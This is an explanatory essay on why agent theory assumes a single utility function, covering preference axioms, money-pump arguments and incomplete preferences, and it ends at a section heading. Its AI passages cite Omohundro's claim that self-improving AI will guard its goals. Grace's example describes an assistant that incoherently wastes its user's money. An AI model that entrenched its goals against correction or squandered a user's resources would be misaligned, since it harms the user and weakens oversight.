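# Why agent theory assumes a single utility function, and whether preference loops and interpretability justify it

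## What a single utility function is and what it assumes

In economics, decision theory and artificial intelligence, a utility function assigns each outcome a real number, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent likes better. The agent can be a person, an animal, a firm or a program. An agent with a single utility function picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Frank Ramsey sketched a way of measuring utility in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory its best-known form in 1944. Economists now routinely model choice this way, and many researchers who study the risks of advanced AI reason about future systems in the same terms.

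The description is compact, but not every agent fits it. An agent's preferences need a particular shape before any such function can represent them.

### Preferences, ties and gaps

A café customer who would rather have coffee than orange juice has a preference between them. The same customer is indifferent between two glasses of water from the same jug, and even the smallest improvement to one glass, such as a slice of lemon, would make the customer prefer it.

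Coffee and tea can be harder. In an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, which Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, retells, neither drink tastes better than the other. A little sugar improves the tea, yet the sweetened tea is still no better than the coffee. Compare four quarters and a dollar bill: add a penny to either side and the tie breaks. So the quarters and the bill are equal in value, while the tea and the coffee stand in some other relation. Incomparability here means just this: the agent has no preference between two options and is not indifferent either, so that slightly improving one does not settle the choice. (Chang's own term is "on a par". Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, treats parity as a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside better, worse and equal, and not as a failure to compare. For the question of whether numbers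 can represent the agent, the label makes no difference.)

An agent's preference relation is its pairwise ranking of all its options. Write A ≻ B when the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B when it is indifferent, and A ≽ B when either of these holds, so that A is at least as good as B. Two conditions on this relation do most of the work in what follows:

- Completeness: for any options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
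- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A customer who cannot rank tea against coffee violates completeness. One who prefers coffee to juice, juice to milk and milk to coffee has a preference loop, which violates transitivity.

How strong an assumption completeness is depends on what a preference is. If "the agent prefers A" only means that the agent chooses A, completeness holds automatically, because the agent always ends up doing something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and then gaps seem quite possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, where it is unclear whether a rational agent must have a view. Many decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that the agent could fill in any gaps without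 breaking the other rules. Economics textbooks tend to stipulate completeness. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes preferences as answers to a questionnaire about every pair of options, where the only possible answers are "I prefer x", "I prefer y" and "I regard them as equally desirable".

Some philosophers also doubt transitivity. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by looks. Larry Temkin and others see no reason why those three verdicts should form a consistent ranking. John Broome replies that a car's desirability should not depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison does change what the buyer gets, the option was not fully described, and a full description will restore transitivity. Broome's reply has a drawback, discussed below.

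### From a ranking to numbers

If the customer can rank four drinks as coffee ≻ juice ≻ milk ≻ water, one utility function assigns each drink the number of drinks ranked below it. Water gets 0, milk 1, juice 2 and coffee 3.

The recipe works for any finite set of options, including sets with ties, because the preferences are transitive and complete. If A ≻ B, then by transitivity everything below B is also below A, and so is B, so A's count is higher. If A ∼ B, the same options lie below both, so their counts are equal. Completeness guarantees that every pair falls under one of these cases. Osborne and Rubinstein use a variant that removes the lowest-ranked options and labels them 1, then removes the lowest of what remains and labels them 2, and so on.

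These numbers show only the order of preference. For a ranking a ≻ b ∼ c ≻ d, Osborne and Rubinstein give the values 5, −1, −1 and −17, but 3, 1, 1 and 0 would represent it equally well, so the value −17 doesn't mean that d is very bad.

The construction also runs backwards: any agent that one number per option can represent must have complete and transitive preferences, because real numbers are themselves ordered that way. Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal, and "at least as large as" is transitive. Try to write down a loop. Coffee over juice, juice over milk and milk over coffee would require

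u(coffee) > u(juice) > u(milk) > u(coffee),

which makes u(coffee) larger than itself. Now try the gap between tea and coffee. Neither is better, so neither number can be larger, so u(tea) = u(coffee). Sugar improves the tea, so u(sweet tea) > u(tea) = u(coffee), and the customer would have to prefer sweet tea to coffee. By assumption the customer does not. No cleverer choice of numbers helps in either case.

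With infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity may not be enough to guarantee a utility function. Suppose an agent ranks pairs (a, b), where a can be any real number and b is 1 or 2, first by a and then, to break ties, by b. This ranking is complete and transitive. But a utility function would need u(a, 2) > u(a, 1) for every a, and u(a′, 1) > u(a, 2) for any larger number a′. The intervals from u(a, 1) to u(a, 2) would then never overlap, and since each contains a fraction, there would have to be a different fraction for every real number. That is impossible, because the fractions can be put in a numbered list and the real numbers cannot. Dean gives a proof in *Utility Maximization 2* that no such function exists. A single number can therefore fail to capture an absolute priority of one consideration over another, even when an agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

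### Adding risk

Counting no longer works once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a faulty vending machine delivers coffee half the time and water half the time. On the counts above, the machine averages 1.5, which is worse than juice at 2. But the numbers 10, 2, 1 and 0 rank the drinks the same way, and with them the machine averages 5, which is better than juice. Comparing risky options therefore requires numbers whose gaps are meaningful, as well as their order.

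Von Neumann and Morgenstern got that meaning out of preferences between gambles. Write pA + (1 − p)C for a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Completeness and transitivity now apply to gambles as well as to sure outcomes, and two further axioms join them:

- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p for which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Some mix of the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the middle one.
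- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third option into both sides, at the same probability, does not change which side the agent prefers.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences over all gambles on a finite set of outcomes satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … over its possible outcomes.

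We can construct the utility function from the agent's choices between gambles. We assign the customer's favorite drink, coffee, a utility of 1 and their least favorite, water, a utility of 0. For each drink in between, we offer the customer a choice between that drink for certain and a machine that gives coffee with probability p and water otherwise. The drink's utility is the value of p at which the customer is indifferent between the two options. For example, juice might have a utility of 0.75 and milk 0.25.

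| Drink | Drinks ranked below it | u: chance of coffee that makes the gamble equally good | The same utilities rescaled, 4u + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Juice | 2 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Milk | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the customer can choose between milk for certain and a machine that gives juice half the time and water half the time. Independence lets us replace the juice with the 75% coffee gamble, which the customer finds equally good. The machine then gives coffee with an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and water otherwise, assuming that only overall chances matter and not the number of stages in the gamble. Milk is as good as a 0.25 chance of coffee. Independence also implies that a bigger chance of the best drink is better than a smaller one, so by transitivity the customer chooses the machine. The core of the proof is that once every prize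 has been replaced this way, a gamble's expected utility is its overall chance of the best outcome.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant and then adding another constant gives a new function that represents the same preferences. In the last column of the table, for example, the juice-or-water machine now averages 2.5 and still beats milk at 2. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Preferences therefore determine u except for its scale and zero point, so a utility has no meaningful absolute level. We also can't tell from two people's utility functions which of them cares more about getting coffee, so any attempt to add up several utility functions needs weights from some other source.

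Both new axioms have critics. Continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for ten dollars, and many people say they would never take such a gamble. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

The French economist Maurice Allais published a harder challenge to independence in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between a sure $2,400 and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is between a gamble that pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and one that pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. Both pay nothing on the other tickets. Many of the same people choose the $2,500 gamble. Set u($0)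 = 0. The first preference requires u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.66 u($2,400), which simplifies to 0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500). The second requires the reverse. Neither choice looks foolish, but no utility function for money fits both.

The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, as they are in a casino. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit doesn't have known probabilities to work with. In 1954, Leonard Savage addressed this by deriving probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences. If someone would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, they presumably think heads is more likely. Agents who satisfy Savage's longer list of axioms act on one utility function and one set of probabilities, and both can be worked out from their preferences.

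### As if, inside, or by design

"The agent has a utility function" can mean three quite different things, and arguments about AI often slide between them.

The theorems establish only the as-if reading, on which the agent's choices match those of something that maximises a utility function. Osborne and Rubinstein say explicitly that a person need not derive preferences from the function that represents them. They describe a cinema-goer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. In a cinema with 2,000 seats, their construction assigns every seat a utility from 1 to 2,000, but the cinema-goer has only the two-step rule in mind.

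The as-if reading can also become too easy to satisfy. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a forum post that separates several claims of this kind about AI, points out that every program behaves as if it maximised some utility function. Any program perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the complete history of what the program actually does and 0 to every other history. Broome's defence of transitivity faces a similar problem. If a theorist may redescribe options freely, so that "coffee when the alternative was juice" and "coffee when the alternative was milk" count as different options, then any loop disappears, and the claim that the agent has no loops no longer predicts anything. The as-if reading therefore has content only if someone first fixes what counts as the same option.

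On the mechanism reading, some part of the agent stores or computes the utility numbers, and the agent uses them to choose. Behaviour alone cannot establish this. Another commenter on the same post uses the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a moving quantity from noisy readings, to show that a system can act as if it first worked out probabilities and then maximised expected value without having separate parts for each step.

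On the design reading, people who build artificial agents should give them a single utility function, or at least analyse them by that standard. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish this recommendation from the claim that utility functions describe human choice well, and they reject both. They argue that engineers could instead build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't combine into one utility function. The recommendation needs its own justification, and it is doubtful that the theorems provide one. In a 2011 article listed on PhilArchive, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue that theorems of this type can neither define an agent's utilities nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility.

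### Two reasons for one function, and a rival picture

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an influential case for the single function in a 2008 talk, which draws on all three readings and contains both of the usual justifications. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argues that any agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, or others can exploit it. He says a self-improving AI will notice this, remove its own irrationalities, and want its utility function explicitly represented and well protected.

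One argument for assuming a single utility function is that an agent with circular preferences can be exploited. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. An adversary can also set up a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent poorer. This argument adds to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which links axioms about preferences to a utility function and does not cover losses.

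The other justification for a single utility function is clarity. A goal buried in an algorithm is easy to damage by accident. Omohundro's example is a book-loving agent that starts burning books after a mutation or a malicious suggestion. The companion paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), therefore concludes that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In Omohundro's account, the system needs this clarity so that its later versions keep serving its present goals. Clarity also makes the agent interpretable to outside observers. If one function holds everything an agent is after, people can in principle read it, check it and use it to predict what the agent will do.

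The rival view is that one agent has several utility functions, or sub-utilities. Omohundro remarks that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational, and asks how a robot that wants to play both chess and checkers should weigh the two. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a parent who ranks one option at least as high as another only when every child does. This ranking is transitive, but it leaves two options unranked whenever two children disagree about them. Schoenfield discusses a similar model for tea and coffee, in which a set of value functions replaces the single one. How such an agent behaves depends on its aggregation rule, the procedure that turns several sub-utilities into one choice. The parent's rule is unanimity. Other agents could use a majority vote or a weighted sum, which multiplies each sub-utility by a fixed weight and adds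 the results, producing a single utility function again.

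## How a preference loop can be exploited

Omohundro's traveller, who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago, wastes only time and energy. A money pump adds someone who profits from the circling. Suppose an agent holds A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to give up a few dollars for the option it prefers. A trader offers C in exchange for A plus one dollar. The agent prefers C, so it pays. The trader then offers B for C plus a dollar, and after that A for B plus a dollar, and the agent pays each time. It now holds A again and is three dollars poorer. It still has the same cyclic preferences, so the trader can start over.

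The exploit depends on the assumption that the agent prefers each swap strongly enough to pay for it, because an agent that never paid would lose nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends this assumption by arguing that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would pay some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to swap. The agent could give up something other than money, but it must mind the loss, because an agent that doesn't mind having less money does nothing irrational by handing it over.

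### Three jobs and a department head

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, published the first story of this kind and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A cynical department head offers a certain Mr. S. three jobs:

- A: full professor, at $5,000 a year
- B: associate professor, at $5,500
- C: assistant professor, at $6,000

Mr. S. prefers job A to job B because A's higher rank is worth more to him than the extra $500 that B pays. He prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because C pays $1,000 more, which outweighs the difference in rank. Each preference has a sensible reason, but together they form a loop. The department head charges him $25 to move from C to B and another $25 to move from B to A, then points out that he would rather have C, the job he started with.

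The 1955 paper uses the bribes to illustrate a simpler complaint. Davidson and colleagues define a rational choice as one that selects an option to which the agent prefers no other, but for every job, Mr. S. prefers another. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) identifies a gap in this kind of argument. Preferences between pairs of jobs do not settle what Mr. S. prefers when all three are available. He may treat the three-way choice as a different problem and happily take B. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz) calls a loop benign if the agent can still choose sensibly from the whole set and vicious if it can't. An agent with a benign loop can choose among all three options, so the case against the loop has to come from sequences of trades.

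### Seeing the trades coming

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that Mr. S. can stop accepting offers if he sees where they lead. A defender of the money pump can't answer by assuming that Mr. S. doesn't know what is coming, because losing money to someone who knows more than you is no sign of irrational preferences. So suppose he knows every offer in advance and uses backward induction. He works out what he would do at the last offer, uses that prediction to decide about the offer before it, and so on back to the first.

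He starts with A, and each swap costs a dollar, as above. If he reached the last offer, he would hold B, having already paid two dollars, and he would pay a third for A. Accepting the middle offer therefore means ending with A and three dollars poorer, while refusing it means keeping C and being one dollar poorer. He prefers C to A anyway, so he would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between keeping A for free and paying a dollar for C. He prefers C enough to pay the dollar, and he makes no further swaps.

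By the 1990s many philosophers took this to mean that foresight prevents money pumps. Rabinowicz had said so too, but in 1997 he found a pump that works despite foresight. If Mr. S. refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it, up to a total of three offers. If Mr. S. refuses the middle offer, he no longer ends with C, because he would accept the repeated offer and end with B. He would rather pay for A than end with B, so he accepts the trades.

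This pump can fail because it depends on a prediction about what Mr. S. would do after refusing an offer that, by the same reasoning, he should have accepted. Someone who has just acted irrationally has less reason to trust himself to act rationally next time, so Mr. S. might predict different moves after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz solved this problem in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) by asking for the payment first. In their version, Mr. S. holds A and knows that he will get at most three offers. Accepting any of them ends the dealing.

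| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | What he predicts refusing would bring | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays $1 and keeps A | Moves to offer 2 | B | Pays, since A less $1 beats B |
| 2 | Swaps A for B | Moves to offer 3 | C | Swaps, since B beats C |
| 3 | Swaps A for C | Keeps A | A | Swaps, since C beats A |

Mr. S. reasons from the bottom row up. At offer 3 he would take C, because he prefers it to A. If he refused offer 2, he would therefore end up with C. He prefers B to C, so he would take B. If he refused offer 1, he would therefore end up with B. He prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so he pays the dollar. Yet if he had refused all three offers, he would have kept A for free.

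This argument does not depend on how Mr. S. behaves after a mistake. If he could reach offer 3 without having made an irrational choice, he would still be rational there and would take C, and he would have known this at offer 2. Refusing B at offer 2 would then have been irrational, which contradicts the assumption. If he could rationally reach offer 2, he would take B there, and he would have known this at offer 1. Refusing to pay at offer 1 would then have been irrational, which is again a contradiction, so his only rational choice at offer 1 is to pay.

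The loss can also be large. If small changes in money don't break the loop, Gustafsson can lengthen the scheme until Mr. S. pays more than $1,000,000 at the start. *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* (Gustafsson 2024) explains the whole argument again in one-syllable words, and cites philosophical work from 2020 and 2022 that had not yet taken the point into account.

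Gustafsson accepts that paying the dollar is rational given Mr. S.'s preferences, since Mr. S. can't trust himself to keep A. But Gustafsson criticizes the preference loop, which is the only reason Mr. S. can't keep A for free.

Arif Ahmed proposed a different defence in 2017. Under his rule, an agent considers every possible ending and, where it can, avoids steps that may lead to one it would not pick from the full list. Mr. S. would not pick "A less a dollar" from a list that includes A, so he refuses to pay. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that the proof by contradiction still applies to him, and describes another pump designed to defeat the rule. Mr. S. holds a lottery ticket with an equal chance of each job, and the exploiter offers to go away for one dollar. If Mr. S. refuses, the exploiter will wait for the draw and then offer to swap the job he has won for the one he prefers to it,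 for two dollars. Mr. S. knows that he would accept, whichever job he wins. Refusing therefore gives him an equal chance of each job less two dollars, while paying gives him the same chances less one dollar. He would pick neither over keeping the ticket and paying nothing, so Ahmed's rule can't exclude either, and he pays the one dollar.

### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen's answer was resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and carrying it out even if you would have chosen differently without it. Mr. S. decides at the outset to refuse everything. When the department head finally offers C, he refuses that too, and leaves with A and his dollar. Rabinowicz accepts that this stops the pump. The dispute is over whether refusing C is rational when it is offered.

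McClennen wants a plan that the agent can defend both when making it and when acting on it. According to the chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the defence is that planning saves scarce resources the agent values at both times. This defence suits many ordinary commitments but suits Mr. S. less well. At the start, the plan saves him a dollar. By the last offer, he will keep that dollar whatever he does, and he would rather have C.

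Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and argues that none successfully defends looping preferences. If Mr. S. keeps to the plan while still preferring C, all things considered, he acts against his own preference. If adopting the plan changes his preferences, so that he now wants to keep A, he avoids exploitation by giving up the loop, which supports the argument against loops. If the plan makes him unable to accept C, he has an extra option at the start, binding himself, which the original problem did not contain. An exploiter could attach a cost to that option. If he cares about keeping to plans for its own sake, he is choosing between "A, as planned" and "C, breaking the plan" rather than between A and C, and Gustafsson doubts that a past decision alone gives him any reason to care about that difference.

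These replies rely on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, under which the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still follow from it. What Mr. S. could have had earlier is a sunk cost. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this principle, citing updateless decision theories, in which an agent evaluates a whole policy instead of choosing afresh at each step. Rabinowicz holds that rationality applies to each action locally and so does not require resoluteness, although a resolute agent does avoid the loss.

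Avoiding the loss may be enough for an engineer. A program that plans to refuse every offer and sticks to the plan keeps its money, whether or not philosophers would call its last move rational. Exploitation therefore requires both a preference loop and an agent that chooses afresh at every step.

### Redescribing the options

John Broome's example of Maurice, which Levy retells, shows how a preference loop can disappear when the options are described more precisely. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. Once "home" is split into two options, his ranking has no loop: home without cowardice, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home with cowardice.

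Mr. S. could try the same defence, saying that he prefers B to "A less a dollar, when I could have kept A for free", and refuse to pay at the first offer. But if options can be redescribed without limit in this way, the rule against loops no longer rules anything out. Davidson and colleagues had suggested a more modest redescription in 1955, in which an option today and the same option tomorrow count as different alternatives if someone's valuation of it changes over time.

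Broome therefore limits redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally prefer one to the other. Gustafsson uses a close variant, in which outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Maurice's redescription is allowed, because cowardice is a reasonable thing to care about. Gustafsson thinks Mr. S.'s is not. Given his preferences, Mr. S. knows from the start that he won't keep A for free, so he should treat that chance as already lost. But if Maurice would also choose mountaineering over staying at home when staying wouldn't be cowardly, he has a loop again, and an exploiter can pump him.

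The ban on loops was supposed to restrict only how preferences fit together, not what they are about. With the limit in place, applying the ban requires judging which differences an agent may reasonably care about, and the formal rules don't determine which those are.

### What the pump proves

Suppose an agent has a preference loop and at each step acts on its preferences among the options still open. Some possible series of offers would then lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it fully understands the offers. Gustafsson concludes that preference loops are irrational, however rare such offers are, because he thinks an agent should not need luck to count as rational. He does not claim that loops do harm in practice.

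Rabinowicz accepts that the agent pays but does not think this alone proves that loops are irrational. A sufficiently persistent bookmaker can also exploit someone whose current probabilities conflict with the ones they expect to hold later, and Rabinowicz uses this parallel to question whether exploitability always proves irrationality. David Lewis, writing about bets, treated exploitability as a symptom of holding two conflicting opinions about the value of the same transaction. The person would hold both opinions even if they never met a bookmaker.

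Other critics say that the money pump argument would also condemn agents whose preferences are fine. In their example, an agent receives an endless series of offers, each of which adds to its money, but if it accepts every one, it must return all the gains and pay a fee. An agent that simply prefers more money seems bound to accept each offer and end up poorer. Gustafsson replies that foresight prevents this. If the agent would accept all the later offers, then accepting the first one leads to the loss, so rationality cannot require accepting them all. The agent still has to turn down a larger sum at some point, or never start. Failing to take a sure gain therefore can't show that an agent is irrational, and Gustafsson relies on a narrower fault, paying for what one could have kept.

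The conclusion covers only loops of strict preference. A coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair and still prefer three lumps to one. These preferences violate transitivity without forming such a loop, and Gustafsson needs further premises to rule them out. Completeness needs a separate argument, and philosophers dispute whether any money pump provides one.

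Someone who violates independence can also be exploited. Suppose a person prefers $1 million for certain to a coin flip for $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options, so independence forbids the switch. The person holds a ticket that gives a two-in-three chance of reaching the coin flip, and so a one-in-three chance of $3 million overall. An exploiter offers to go away for a dollar. If the person refuses and reaches the coin flip, the exploiter will offer $1 million for certain in its place, and the person would accept. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to taking a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which the person likes less than keeping the ticket and losing a dollar. So they pay, although they could have kept the ticket for free by turning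 down both offers.

This argument rules out only outright preference reversals. Gustafsson has to assume completeness and transitivity to reach the stronger form of independence included in the usual axioms. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump, in which the exploiter collects a fixed payment but runs an arbitrarily small risk of having to give something up in return.

### From "can be exploited" to "will lose its loops"

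An agent with flawed preferences will not necessarily correct them. Whether agents will correct such flaws matters in debates about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, meaning that their behaviour will fit the axioms, because strong optimisation removes plainly wasteful behaviour. Rohin Shah replied that we cannot predict anything about what an AI will do from its coherence, since any behaviour fits some utility function.

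Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers that an agent's actual preferences may conflict even if an observer can rationalise its behaviour, and that such a conflict gives the agent a reason to change them. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that offers less than the $5 one did. Some utility function fits these choices, but if the program only wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it is wasting the user's money and, by its own preferences, should stop.

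Grace describes three ways such losses could reduce incoherence: the agent may notice the problem and reform itself; its designers, or a selection process that rewards success, may produce more coherent agents; or coherent agents may outcompete the others. She focuses on self-reform and expects it to leave the agent's preferences close to what they were. An agent that has valued a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing something unrelated. It will also waste less, and so pursue its goals more effectively.

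She cautions that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure requires the agent to have something that works like a preference and some way to notice and repair conflicts. She also leaves open whether an incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards, and what the right repair would be.

Mr. S. can break his loop by reversing any one of his three preferences, and his choice determines whether A, B, or C ends up on top. The money pump gives him a reason to reverse one of them, but no reason to pick a particular one. Pressure against loops therefore doesn't determine which goals an agent will have once its loop is broken.

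Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) questions whether the axioms constrain behaviour over time. The axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single moment, among mutually exclusive outcomes. Ngo considers an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to reach Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, the agent may like round trips, and no behaviour can count as incoherent.

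If outcomes are snapshots of the world at one instant, the trip looks like a loop, but this definition has problems too. The traveller never returns to quite the same state, because they are older and have new memories. Snapshots also leave out reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, since you can't tell from any single moment whether the author succeeded. Ngo later added a note doubting that these two definitions were useful, but stood by the post's general argument.

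Ngo's argument applies most strongly to attempts to find a loop just by watching an agent, because the observer has to decide which differences between outcomes count. Grace's argument avoids this problem by looking at the preferences that produce the behaviour, but it then applies only to agents that have such preferences. If an agent has them and its losses are real and frequent, as with an assistant that overpays every week, there is probably some pressure to remove the loops. Even then, the agent can stop losing money without changing its preferences, by learning to refuse certain trades or to stick to a plan.

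## Avoiding loops without a single utility function

The money pump works against agents with preference loops. But an agent can have no loops and still be unable to rank some pairs of options, in which case no single utility function represents its preferences.

Suppose a collector can have one of three things: a painting (A), the same painting with a dollar less in her bank account (A⁻), or a piano (B). She minds losing a dollar, so she prefers A to A⁻. She has no preference between A and B, and a dollar is too little to change that, so she has none between A⁻ and B either. Her one strict preference can't form a loop. Her preferences are transitive and violate only completeness.

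### Gaps are not ties

A single utility function cannot represent the collector's preferences, even if we treat her as indifferent wherever she has no preference. That would make A ∼ B and B ∼ A⁻. Indifference holds in both directions, so A⁻ ≽ B and B ≽ A, and transitivity then gives A⁻ ≽ A. But she prefers A to A⁻, so A⁻ is not at least as good as A.

She could keep the ties by giving up transitivity. Gustafsson considers someone who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar. He argues that indifference this insensitive to small losses behaves just like a gap, so an exploiter who can profit from gaps can profit from it too.

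As with the sugared tea, a small bonus can reveal a gap, even to an observer who sees only her choices. Say the collector picks the painting over the piano, and later agrees to swap the painting for the piano, so that she seems to prefer neither. The observer now offers her the painting plus a dollar in exchange for the piano. If she had been indifferent, she would accept. If she refuses, she has a gap. (The test assumes that she likes money and that her tastes stayed the same between offers.)

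Philosophers call this kind of reasoning the small-improvement argument. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) treats it as one of three variants and finds that none of them necessarily shows a problem for rational choice. If the collector can choose from all three options, for example, only A⁻ would be a mistake. She can sensibly take the painting or the piano, because she prefers no other option to either.

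### A set of functions instead of one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called it perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. Someone might prefer cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the gamble if the chances are reversed, but be unwilling to name the exact chances at which the two options are equally good. Aumann saw no reason why a rational person should have to name them.

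He dropped the axiom and showed that the remaining ones still guarantee a weaker kind of utility function. If the agent prefers x to y, then u(x) > u(y), but a higher number no longer implies a preference. For the collector, we could assign 2 to A, 1 to A⁻, and 0, 1.5 or 3 to B, the piano. All three assignments are consistent with her preference for A over A⁻, but each also ranks the piano relative to A and A⁻, which she doesn't do.

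Using several functions together removes the spurious rankings. The rule is that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set. Two functions are enough for the collector (the numbers exaggerate the value of a dollar to keep the arithmetic simple):

| Function | Painting (A) | Painting less a dollar (A⁻) | Piano (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| u₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both functions put A above A⁻, so she prefers A. They disagree about whether the piano or the painting is better, with or without the dollar, so she has a gap in both cases. She would be indifferent only if each function gave the two options the same number.

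Any transitive preferences can be fitted by some set of functions, as long as every option counts as at least as good as itself. Let each option z have a function that assigns 1 to everything at least as good as z and 0 to everything else. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so no function gives x a lower number than y. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for y assigns 1 to y and 0 to x, so the functions don't unanimously rank x at least as high as y. Conversely, preferences defined by unanimity among functions are always transitive, because "at least as large as" is transitive for each function.

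The construction even covers rankings that use a second consideration only to break ties in the first. Sometimes no single function can represent such a ranking, and the construction then needs infinitely many functions with sudden jumps. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) shows that continuous functions can't represent preferences of this kind.

In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the corresponding theorem for gambles. If preferences over gambles are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau obtains a similar result for agents whose probabilities are also subjective, as in Savage's theory. Without completeness, a set of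 expected utilities replaces the single one.

An agent with several functions could also accept a judgement that only one of them supports. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) compares this rule with unanimity for an agent with one utility function but several candidate probability distributions. Under unanimity, the agent's preferences are transitive but may have gaps. If one supporting distribution is enough, the gaps disappear, but transitivity can fail. This more lenient rule would turn the collector's gaps into the false ties above.

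Unanimity has the odd consequence that an agent can prefer a gamble to what it has without preferring any of the gamble's possible results. Suppose one option raises u₁ by 4 and lowers u₂ by 2, and another lowers u₁ by 2 and raises u₂ by 4. An agent with both functions prefers neither option to what it has, but it does prefer a coin flip between them, because the flip raises each function by 1 on average.

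Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, start from a principle that forbids this. On their principle, one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. They combine it with a principle about lotteries that improve some people's prospects and leave everyone else's just as good, and conclude that many forms of moral and prudential value cannot have gaps. The argument does not involve trades or losses. Someone who accepts unanimity for gambles will have to reject the first principle in cases like the coin flip, and nobody has proved that one of the two must be rejected.

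### The pizza committee

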